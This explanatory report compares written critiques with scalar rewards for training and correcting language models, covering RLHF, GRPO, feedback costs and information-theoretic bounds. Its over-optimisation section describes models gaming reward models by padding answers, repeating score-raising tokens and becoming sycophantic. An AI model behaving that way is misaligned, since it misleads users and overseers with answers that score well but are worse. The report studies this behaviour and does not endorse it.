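# Language feedback versus scalar reward for correcting language model errors, and whether critiques can replace human feedback

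## What are scalar rewards, critiques and automatic critics?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer questions, summarise documents and write code, but some of its output is wrong. Developers correct these errors with feedback on particular answers, and most of that feedback is numerical. A scalar reward is a single number, often just 0 or 1, that expresses how good an answer was. The alternative is a critique (or language feedback), a written comment on what is wrong with an answer or how to fix it.

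People write good critiques, but slowly, so researchers have trained language models to write them. A model that writes critiques is called a critic, and the model whose answers need correcting is called the task model. Sometimes the same model is used for both and critiques its own answers.

### One error, four kinds of feedback

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, a paper on training critics, give a household example. The goal is "put soap in dishwasher", and the model's plan has three steps:

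1. open dishwasher door
2. grab some dish soap
3. put soap in dispenser

The dispenser is still shut at step 3. Feedback on this mistake can take several forms. The critique and the corrected plan below come from the paper, while the score and the preference are illustrations.

| Form | Feedback on the three-step plan |
|---|---|
| Score | 0 (on a scale where 1 is correct) |
| Preference | A four-step plan that includes "open dispenser" is better |
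| Critique | "One cannot put soap in the dispenser without first opening it." |
| Corrected answer | Open dishwasher door; grab some dish soap; open dispenser; put soap in dispenser |

The 0 leaves open whether the plan has a missing step, a superfluous step or the right steps in the wrong order. A finer scale would not help much with that. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for text generation, add that people often find it hard to squeeze their view of an answer into one number, and that their scores vary. Ranking answers tends to be easier for them, but a ranking also lacks detail about what went wrong. (In the table the preference happens to reveal the fix, because the two plans differ by a single line. Two plans written independently would differ in many places, and the preference would not show which difference mattered.)

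A corrected answer contains the most information, but somebody has to do the task to produce it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe critiques as more informative than a score and easier to produce than a full demonstration.

The planning task comes from *Interscript*, in which Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to find faults in machine-written plans. Each worker saw a model's plan next to a reference plan and marked which was worse, then named the type of error, pointed to the faulty step, and explained the fault twice, once in a few words and once as if to a five-year-old. So the same person supplied a preference and several critiques. Workers agreed almost perfectly on which plan was worse (a Fleiss kappa of 0.90, where 1 is complete agreement) and substantially on the type and place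 of the error (0.75). Tandon and colleagues found agreement on the free-text explanations difficult to measure, since two people can describe the same fault in different words. This is a drawback of critiques, which are harder to check for consistency than scores.

Critiques also take different forms. "Insert 'open dispenser' before step 3" specifies an edit. "The dispenser is closed" identifies the fault without saying how to fix it. "You have to open a container before you put something in it" gives a general principle that also applies to other tasks. Which form works best probably depends on who has to act on it. The central claim of *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) is that a critique's usefulness depends on both its content and the model that must act on it.

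### How a number trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. A task model trained this way is called a policy.

For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by estimating the formula from people's choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the basic recipe in three steps:

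1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output one number, to predict those choices.
3. The task model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the task model towards answers with high scores.

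In the usual version of step 2, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores. If it gives the four-step dishwasher plan a 2 and the three-step plan a 1, the formula gives about a 73% chance that a person prefers the four-step plan. A 3-point gap would make it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, so a reward of 2 has meaning only in comparison with other rewards.

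No person reads the answers in step 3, so RLHF already contains an automatic substitute for human feedback, though it supplies only numbers. Where a program can check the answer, as with unit tests for code, developers can instead use the result of the check as the reward. They can also use a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. A judge often writes a short explanation before its verdict, much as a critic writes a comment, but developers use the judge's verdict, whereas they use the comment itself from a critic.

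The algorithm in step 3 still has to turn rewards into changes to the model. One common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the rest. If the group contains $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

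Standard GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, though Lambert discusses a variant that doesn't. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one less likely.

Suppose the task model writes four dishwasher plans, and only one opens the dispenser. That plan gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the good plan an advantage of 0.75 and each faulty plan −0.25. GRPO assigns a plan's advantage to every token in it, so in a faulty plan the words of the correct step "open dishwasher door" receive −0.25, just like those of the wrong step.

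This does less damage if the good plan begins with the same words, because they receive 0.75 there, which roughly cancels the three downward pushes (implementations differ in how they average over answers of different lengths). The remaining pressure falls on the places where the plans differ. Scalar rewards can therefore locate an error by comparing answers, but only if at least one answer is better than the others. If all four plans leave the dispenser shut, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. A person could have named the missing step after looking at any one of those plans.

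### Over-optimisation

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Over-optimisation is training against such a stand-in until its score rises while true quality falls. For example, if reviewers usually preferred longer plans because they less often miss a step, a reward model could learn to reward length whether or not the extra steps were useful. The task model would then learn to pad its plans with pointless steps, and its rewards would go up as the plans got worse.

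Lambert gives real examples of the same kind, such as wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they happen to raise the score. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model scores higher even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what people want.

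In one experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one of these models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert regards this problem as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model. Removing the separate reward model does not seem to solve it, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes a similar decline in methods that train the task model directly on preference data.

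Over-optimisation has also affected a released product. In lecture slides, Lambert discusses a sycophantic model update that OpenAI examined publicly in May 2025. The update did well on benchmarks and testers preferred it in side-by-side trials, but expert testers said it "felt off". OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The expert testers' remark was in effect a very short critique, and it pointed to a problem that the benchmarks and side-by-side trials had not revealed.

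Critiques offer no automatic protection here. If developers train a critic to maximise some score, the critic can over-optimise that score too.

### Four tasks

Correcting an answer with a critique involves several different skills. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, separated them into tasks, and Akyürek and colleagues adopted the division:

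- Answering: the model receives the goal ("put soap in dishwasher") and produces a plan.
- Critiquing: the model receives the goal and the plan, and produces a critique.
- Revising with a critique: the model receives the goal, the plan and the critique, and produces a new plan. The new answer is a revision.
- Revising without a critique, or direct refinement: the model receives the goal and the plan, and produces a new plan. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments the only prompting is the fixed sentence "Improve the answer."

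Saunders and colleagues also defined two yes-or-no tasks that are closer to a judge's work. One is deciding whether an answer contains any flaw, and the other is deciding whether a critique is valid and helpful.

The separation matters because a correction can fail if the critic misses the fault or if the task model botches the repair. In one of Akyürek and colleagues' examples, the goal is to ride the bus, but the plan never gets the rider to a bus stop. The critic correctly pointed out that the rider has to be at the stop first, but the task model added "walk to the bus stop" after the final step, "ride the bus". Someone who looked only at the final plan might have blamed the critic for the task model's mistake.

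Direct refinement, in which a model revises its answer without a critique, is the baseline for measuring whether a critique helps. A model revising the dishwasher plan may fix the closed dispenser without being told about it. An improvement from first answer to revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique helped, and it is more informative to compare the revision with the one the model would have produced without it. Experimenters also give the task model a human critique (gold feedback) and measure how much its answer improves. Akyürek and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound, but it is really a reference point, because a critic could write more useful critiques than a person does. Their own stated goal is to reach human level and eventually exceed it.

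### What a critique is for

The most direct use of a critique is to repair one answer. The task model reads in the critique that the dispenser is closed, then gives the user the four-step plan, which works. The model's parameters don't change, so the next person who asks may well get the three-step plan again.

Developers can instead use critiques to train the task model, so that it gets the plan right the first time. Song and colleagues study the case where critiques are available only during training, because they say users want a good first answer rather than a back-and-forth. They measure success by single-turn accuracy, which is how often the first answer is right without feedback. One of their methods is self-distillation, which trains the model to answer without feedback the way it answers with feedback. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes recent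 work that combines written critiques with scalar rewards and lets the model learn from both its first answers and its revisions.

A critique can also help someone else judge the answer. A hurried reviewer might approve the three-step plan, but a note about the dispenser would make this less likely. Saunders and colleagues built their critics mainly for this purpose, and the critics helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Reward models can use critiques too. *EnGRICH* (2026) draws general criteria from human critiques and uses them to train reward models that write out their reasoning, including on data where people had recorded only which answer was better.

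A critique that works for one of these uses may fail for another. "Insert 'open dispenser' before step 3" is nearly ideal for repairing this plan, but a model trained on many such instructions might learn little about containers in general. A reviewer may only need to be told which line to check.

All of this research addresses two questions: whether critiques correct a model's errors better than scores do, and whether models can write the critiques. Human critiques might be far more useful than scores even if automatic critics are too unreliable to replace human ones. Experiments can test the first question by comparing human critiques with scores or with direct refinement, and the second by replacing the human author with an automatic critic and keeping everything else fixed. The second question would matter much less if people could write all the critiques that a model needs.

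## Why can people not supply the feedback that a running model needs?

The usual argument for automatic critics starts from a shortage of human ones. Akyürek and colleagues (2023) make it in one sentence, calling the collection of human feedback "infeasible in an online setting", where a model has to produce a rapid stream of outputs. They give no figures before asking whether a second model could write the critiques. But "online" has two meanings in this research, and people may fail to keep up for several reasons, only some of which an automatic critic would remove.

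### Two meanings of "online"

Akyürek and colleagues consider a deployed model. When a user asks it for a dishwasher plan, the critique has to arrive before the user acts on the plan. Repairing the plan this way doesn't change the model, so the next plan will need a critique too.

Other researchers use "online" for a way of training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, compare three schedules for collecting people's choices between answers:

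- Offline: people compare answers from the starting model, and all later training relies on those choices.
- Periodic: developers go back to people at intervals (every 400 batches of 64 choices, in these experiments) with answers from the newest version, then retrain.
- Online: the reward model and the policy both change after every batch of 64 choices.

A critique that takes ten minutes to write can still be useful during training, because no user is waiting for an answer. It comes too late only if the model has changed so much in the meantime that the critique no longer applies. People also don't need to judge every answer, because a reward model can extend their judgments to answers they never saw.

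*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes an ideal version of RLHF in which people respond to every answer, and calls it usually infeasible because of the cost. Developers typically collect a fixed set of human preferences instead, which is much cheaper, but the preferences go out of date.

### Why feedback on old answers goes stale

In the earlier example, the reward model learned to favour longer plans. Once the policy has started to pad its plans, another 10,000 comparisons of its early plans would not correct the reward model, because among those plans, the longer ones did tend to be better.

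*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the problem mathematically. A reward model that cannot exactly represent human judgment learns the approximation that best fits the answers in its training data. Once the policy writes different answers, a different approximation would be best, and the reward model cannot learn it from the old kind of data, even in unlimited amounts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) attributes the problem to collecting preferences only once. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike any it learned from.

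The remedy is to collect new labels from people as training proceeds. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt, in which researchers retrained the reward model 19 times over two million training episodes and paused training whenever the human labels fell behind schedule. Fresh labels mattered for summarisation but not for simpler tasks of changing a text's style. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers compared answers from the best policy so far, to give the reward model more examples of high-scoring answers. One worry was that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, which would make the new data less varied too.

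Critiques probably stop being useful in a more obvious way than scores do. The critique "Insert 'open dispenser' before step 3" is useless once the model always opens the dispenser. A general remark about opening containers stays true, but the model has nothing left to learn from it.

### How long a review takes

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed paid annotators who worked on short summaries of Reddit posts. On average, choosing between two summaries took 61.5 seconds, writing a critique of one took 182.5 seconds, and writing an ideal summary took 195.5 seconds. These averages exclude times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. Writing a critique therefore took about three times as long as comparing two summaries and almost as long as writing one, and the 13-second difference between the last two could be due to chance.

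Professional work takes much longer to review. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, experts took an average of 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages, to grade work on a task they had not seen before (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). A reviewer who already knew the task and its reference files would presumably be quicker. Experts took 404 minutes to do the average task themselves, while OpenAI's GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes.

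Patwardhan and colleagues also modelled a worker who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$E[T] = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the expert's own time and $w$ the share of cases in which the model's work beats the expert's. For GPT-5, $w$ was 39%, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model alone was 90 times as fast as an expert, but the model plus a reviewer was only 1.12 times as fast.

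A better model raises $w$, but only up to a point. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that even an instant model whose work never needed redoing would leave the 109 minutes of review, so the speed-up could not exceed 404/109, or about 3.7. Only faster review would raise that limit. These figures show what Akyürek and colleagues' sentence left out, which is that people can review every answer before use, but the whole system then runs at the reviewers' pace. That pace may be acceptable for a legal contract but is hardly acceptable for a chatbot.

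### The arithmetic of a training run

Giving feedback for training could take a person thousands of hours. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used up to roughly 100,000 graded answers when training directly on an expert's grades, with a stronger model in the role of the expert. If a person spent ten minutes on each answer, the grading would take 100,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 16,700 hours, or about eight working years of 2,080 hours.

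Ten minutes is a reasonable assumption for reading a thousand-word text and commenting on it. The table varies this time, using rounded measurements: about one minute for a comparison of summaries, three for a critique of a summary, and 109 for a piece of professional work. The last column uses a much larger run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, about 5.3 million in all.

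| Minutes per answer | Hours for all of 100,000 | Hours for one in ten | Hours for one in a hundred | Hours for all of 5.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 170 | 17 | 89,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 266,000 |
| 10 | 16,700 | 1,670 | 167 | 887,000 |
| 109 | 182,000 | 18,200 | 1,820 | 9,700,000 |

A hundred people could do eight working years of feedback in a month. At about $47 an hour, the wage implied by GDPval, this would cost around $790,000, which a large developer could afford. So the standard illustration of the problem is weaker than it looks, at least for a single run on a task that many people can judge.

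If people graded the R1-Zero run's answers at ten minutes each, the work would take about 427 working years and cost about $42 million. Training cannot continue until the rewards arrive, so even a staff of 512 graders working round the clock would delay it by 72 days in total.

Current runs are at least as demanding. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used 2,048 answers per training step, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a batch size of 8,192. At ten minutes per answer, reviewing a single step of 8,192 answers would take 34 people a full working week. Smaller research projects also produce many answers. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools, reports 640,000 attempts in 500 steps.

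Developers handle these volumes by automating the feedback. DeepSeek graded R1-Zero's answers with fixed rules, which compared a mathematical result with the known solution or ran code against tests. For the later R1 model, which also had to handle requests that no program can check, DeepSeek added reward models. It trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using another language model to judge which answer in each pair was better. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them risked over-optimisation.

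### What human and automatic feedback cost

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that one human preference label costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. A machine-made label cost them between one and two cents, including generating the conversation. They spent the same amount on each kind and used the labels to train three small models.

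At matched budgets of up to $1,000, the machine-made labels did at least as well on helpfulness as any of the human datasets, and better on summarisation. Human labels overtook the best machine-made result on helpfulness in two of the three models, but only after $13,000 of spending, and they never caught up on summarisation. A language model judged these results and might favour machine-made data, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The results suggest that machine-made labels are a good way to start, but their gains flattened out within a few hundred dollars, whereas those from human labels kept growing.

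The cost of human feedback varies widely, from a crowdworker's $1.30 to an expert's $86. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume $100 per expert-labelled item, which is close to the GDPval figure. They estimate that data-labelling companies' 2024 revenue was 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs behind that year's leading models. The comparison is loose, since labelling revenue covers far more than those runs, but it suggests that developers still pay people. Much of the money presumably buys questions with checkable answers, which a person writes once and a program can then use to grade any number of attempts.

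### Too few experts, and answers too hard to judge

More money buys more hours of feedback only if enough qualified people exist. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of professional experience (the average was 14), then put candidates through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. For some research topics, far fewer people are qualified. If only twenty people could judge a certain kind of research plan, judging 100,000 plans at ten minutes each would take each of them about five months of full-time work.

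Experts also disagree with each other. In GDPval, two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time, so one review does not settle whether an answer is good, and each extra review takes as many hours as the first. An automatic critic could ease this shortage to the extent that it has the expertise. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% between experts. But it only picked the better of two pieces of work, which is probably easier than explaining what is wrong with one, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

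Some answers may be too hard for anyone to judge. Ye and Benton distinguish these from answers that people could judge but that arrive too fast or in too large a number. Akyürek and colleagues argue about the speed and number of answers. They tested household plans, summaries and alphabetical lists, which almost anyone can check. But Asghari and colleagues expect comparing answers to become too hard for people as AI advances. More reviewers or a bigger budget would not help much with that problem.

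An automatic critic helps with hard answers only if people can check its critiques. A person may need an hour to find the missing step in a long plan but only seconds to confirm a critic's claim that the dispenser is closed. Saunders and colleagues' critics helped people check summaries in this way, and OpenAI later built a critic for code. Asghari and colleagues similarly suggest having a person validate a model's explanation of why one answer is better. If people can check neither the answer nor the critique, developers have no sure way to tell an accurate critic from a merely persuasive one.

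### Do people need to review everything?

Chatbot users can't give feedback in time to stop an error, because they can only react to an answer after receiving it. They already tell the chatbot when it is wrong, at no cost to the developer, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* mentions ChatGPT as a case where OpenAI could collect human reactions at scale. Such reactions can help train the next version.

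Developers can also ask people about only a sample of answers. Asghari and colleagues' online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices between answers to match offline training on 200,000, partly because it asked about the pairs on which its reward model was most uncertain. At 61.5 seconds each, 20,000 choices would take one person about 340 hours, or two months of work. However, a reward model trained on human feedback made these choices instead of people, who are slower and may be less consistent. Careful selection also does not always help, since Ye and Benton found it no better than picking answers at random.

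A sample of human feedback can also be too small. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 230 human-labelled summary pairs, the share of its summaries that a judge preferred to reference summaries fell from 41% to 20%. It took about 6,000 pairs to get back to the starting level.

Reviewing a sample works much less well for answers that are about to reach users, because nobody corrects the answers outside the sample. Among the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to an expert's work in GDPval, other experts rated roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers checked one deliverable in ten at random, about nine in ten of the catastrophic ones would still reach users. Reviewers would catch more with a tool that flagged risky answers, but that tool would be an automatic judge.

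The strongest objection to the original argument is that feedback used in training need not be repeated each time the model is used. Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on critiques so that it would need no human help later. At the pace they measured, 5,000 critiques take about 250 hours, however many summaries the model later writes. Akyürek and colleagues set this option aside because they wanted to correct models such as GPT-3, which outsiders often could not retrain. A developer can retrain its own model, but it has to collect new feedback as the model changes, and the trained model will still make some mistakes.

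The claim by Akyürek and colleagues therefore holds only in a narrower form. People cannot critique every answer from a fast model before someone uses it, unless the model slows to their pace, and they cannot grade every answer in a training run of millions. They can still guide such a run with hundreds or thousands of hours of work on new answers, as long as they can judge those answers and a model extends their judgments to the rest. Because people can spend so little time per answer, it matters a lot how much information each piece of feedback carries.

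## How much more does a critique tell a model than a score?

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It usually carries less, because the result is partly predictable. If a fraction $p$ of a model's answers pass, the average information in one result is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when half the answers pass, and about 0.08 bits when 1% pass. At a 1% pass rate, a pass is surprising and carries about 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred answers. The other ninety-nine results are expected failures, which carry about 0.015 bits each. The formula is symmetrical, so the average is also about 0.08 bits when 99% of answers pass.

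A score on a finer scale can carry more information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on how much models can learn from rewards, argues that a 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, but that a model probably couldn't use more than a few of them. Answers have also become very long, and a reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before a pass/fail score gives it one bit of feedback.

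Scores give a model little information, even over a large training run. The grades for the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run contain at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The AI company Thinking Machines makes this calculation in *LoRA Without Regret*, its study of a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. One run in the study used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards held at most 320,000 bits. Training an add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the full model. This would be expected if the rewards contain little information, but the experiment did not measure how many bits the model took in.

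### When every answer fails

Suppose again that 1% of answers pass, and GRPO samples answers in groups of eight. The chance that all eight fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. The model learns nothing from those groups, as with the four dishwasher plans that all left the dispenser shut. Larger groups help only partly, since about 53% of groups of 64 would still contain no passing answer.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the probability that a group of $G$ answers produces no update as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that a single answer passes. This is the chance that the answers all pass or all fail, and GRPO gets no update in either case. They applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using records of how often a small Llama model had solved each one. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no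 update, and at 64, 17% still would. The model had failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups that produce no update and samples others in their place, which avoids wasted updates but doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models performed worse when more of their problems had no correct attempt (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a worse model would fail more problems anyway.

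The zero update also occurs only because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses a fixed threshold instead, so every answer in an all-fail group gets −1. This pushes the model away from those answers and makes a success slightly more likely. But at a success rate of about 1%, eight failures provide only about 0.12 bits of information in total. Song and colleagues calculate that learning from rewards alone can take on the order of one divided by the success rate, here about 100 attempts, to estimate even one component of the update reliably.

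A critique can give information about any of those failures. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, independently of the others. It then passes about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$), and the pass/fail result carries 0.08 bits. A comment that names the first wrong step carries 1.6 bits on average, about twenty times as much. A comment that also gives the correct step carries even more.

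### A theory of learning from comments

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (ICML 2026), Xu, Nie and colleagues worked out how much such comments can speed up learning. In their set-up, a learner gives an answer, reads a comment on it and tries again. Each answer also has a reward that the learner never sees. They measured the learner's performance by regret, the total reward it loses compared with giving the best answer every time.

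The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing the problem fully enough to determine the reward of every possible answer. For the dishwasher, one hypothesis might be that the dispenser is already open, and another that somebody has to open it first. A "hypothesis verifier" compares each hypothesis with each comment and penalises those that conflict. It can rule a hypothesis out but cannot prove one right. A score of 0 for the three-step plan rules out only the hypotheses under which that plan works. The critique "One cannot put soap in the dispenser without first opening it" also rules out those under which the plan fails because of the soap or the order of the steps.

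Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, repeats three steps:

1. Drop the hypotheses that fit the comments clearly worse than the best-fitting one does.
2. If some answer is best under every remaining hypothesis, give that answer.
3. Otherwise, give the answer with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts, and read the comment on it.

The transfer eluder dimension measures how difficult a problem is to learn from comments, and extends an older measure for learning from rewards. It is the length of the longest possible series of attempts, each followed by a comment, in which every attempt's reward was still in doubt beforehand. A reward is in doubt if two hypotheses both fit the earlier comments but disagree substantially about it. If the dimension is small, a few comments are enough to determine the reward for every answer. It is infinite when the comments are random text.

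The main example is a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $S$ options for each step, where an answer earns a reward only if every step is right. The last column of the table uses $L = 5$ and $S = 10$, like a combination lock with five dials of ten digits.

| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the bound | $S = 10$, $L = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Place of the first error | $S \times L$ | 50 |
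| Place of the first error and its correction | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

With pass/fail feedback, each failure rules out just one of the 100,000 combinations of a five-dial lock. If the feedback identifies the first wrong dial, the learner can set the dials in order, trying at most ten digits on each. If the feedback also gives the correct digit, the learner needs at most one correction per dial.

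These figures are bounds on difficulty, not counts of attempts. Someone trying combinations systematically would need about 50,000 attempts on average with pass/fail feedback, about 23 if told where the first error is, and five or six if also told the correction. HELiX's regret guarantee depends on the square root of the dimension, so a drop from 100,000 to 50 improves that part of the guarantee about 45-fold rather than 2,000-fold. A large dimension also doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Xu and colleagues describe a case with an infinite dimension that HELiX solves after one comment, because the comment states the best answer.

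The lock example also exaggerates the gap for language models, which don't start from random guesses. If a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, it passes 59% of the time, and the pass/fail result carries 0.98 bits. The location of the first error carries 1.9 bits, so the advantage is about twofold rather than twentyfold. By this measure, critiques have the largest advantage over scores on tasks the model nearly always fails.

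Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that learning from comments is no harder than learning from scores if the comments contain at least as much information about the reward as a score would and the learner can extract that information. Not every comment is that informative. For example, "nice choice of soap" may not indicate whether the plan works.

The exponential gap is a theorem about idealised problems. The experiments do not test whether comments help a model more than scores, because every method received the same text feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Battleship and Minesweeper, and HELiX generally collected more reward than ordinary prompting with the game's history, but used about four times as many tokens.

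### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantees hold under three conditions:

- The truth is among the learner's hypotheses.
- The learner can interpret the feedback, at least well enough to notice when a hypothesis conflicts with it.
- The feedback is unbiased. It can contain random mistakes, but on average the true hypothesis must fit it at least as well as any other.

If the true hypothesis is not among the model's candidates, HELiX keeps whichever wrong one fits the feedback best. For example, a model that never considers that the dispenser is closed might read every complaint about its plan as a complaint about the soap. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at 96% of steps. That is reassuring for Battleship, where the rules are fixed and the reports of hits and misses are always accurate, but nobody can list all the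 possible hypotheses for an essay or a research plan.

Accurate feedback may also contain all the information a model needs to fix an error and still make the model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small language models that call software tools and see an error message when a call fails. Seeing the failed call and its error message made all six models tested more likely to repeat the call. When the models wrote their most likely next call, it matched the failed one token for token in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in context, which the models tended to copy. The error message slightly increased the effect on this benchmark, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again.

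The assumption of unbiased feedback matters most when the critics are models. HELiX can tolerate occasional random errors because it drops a hypothesis only when its average fit is poor. But a systematic error adds a loss to the bound that grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so more comments from the same source don't average it out.

Comments that rule out many combinations do so even when they are wrong. Suppose the lock opens at 4-7-1-9-3, and a learner that believes every comment tries 4-7-2-0-0. The correct comment is that the third dial is wrong. If the critic confidently objects to the 4 instead, the learner discards all 10,000 combinations that begin with 4, including the solution, and spends the rest of its time searching the other 90,000. A mistaken "fail" would rule out only the combination tried, and would do harm only if that combination was the solution. A mistaken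 "pass" would be as bad as the false critique, because it would end the search.

In practice, models often accept the feedback they are given. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which three versions of a chemistry model were told that their answers were wrong, even when they were right. They abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. At those rates, calling every answer wrong would lower accuracy unless fewer than about a fifth of the answers were originally right. The message gave no reasons, so the experiment measured only the effect of being told an answer is wrong, and a detailed false critique might have a larger or smaller effect.

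The apparent source of a claim also matters. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer attributed to someone else. Among questions the models otherwise answered correctly, they switched to the wrong answer 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert and 12.5% of the time when it attributed it to a majority. Ravikiran and Vohra acknowledge that deferring to an expert is often sensible, but it means that a critic can persuade a model partly by seeming authoritative rather than by giving good evidence. Training on critiques may make this worse, since *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately. The assumption would also fail if the critic shared the task model's blind spots, because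 its errors would all be in the same direction.

### A longer comment is not always a more informative one

Counting bits can overstate how much more information a critique gives a model than a score does, because many of the critique's bits concern its wording. Oxford AIGI estimates that a token of ordinary text contains about 3 bits that a well-trained model could not have predicted. By that measure, a 20-token critique contains about 60 bits, while a pass/fail reward contains at most one. But "The dispenser is shut" and "you forgot to open the dispenser" lead to the same repair, even though most of their words differ.

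A critique can contain no more information than a score. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses "The generated solution is incorrect" as its simplest critique, which gives only the pass/fail result. Another version adds the correct answer, and a third evaluates the solution step by step. All three are language feedback, but an experiment that used only the first would provide little evidence about the value of the other two.

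Scores have a similar problem, because a result can be unpredictable without being informative. The useful quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the truth would reduce uncertainty about the result:

$$I = H(\text{result}) - H(\text{result given the truth})$$

Grades assigned by coin flip have 1 bit of entropy each, but they carry no information because they don't depend on whether the answers are right. If half the answers are right and a grader misjudges one in ten at random, each grade carries about 0.53 bits of information instead of the 1 bit an error-free grader would provide. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) likewise points out that when people compare two answers, an even split in their choices could mean that the answers are equally good or that the people weren't paying attention.

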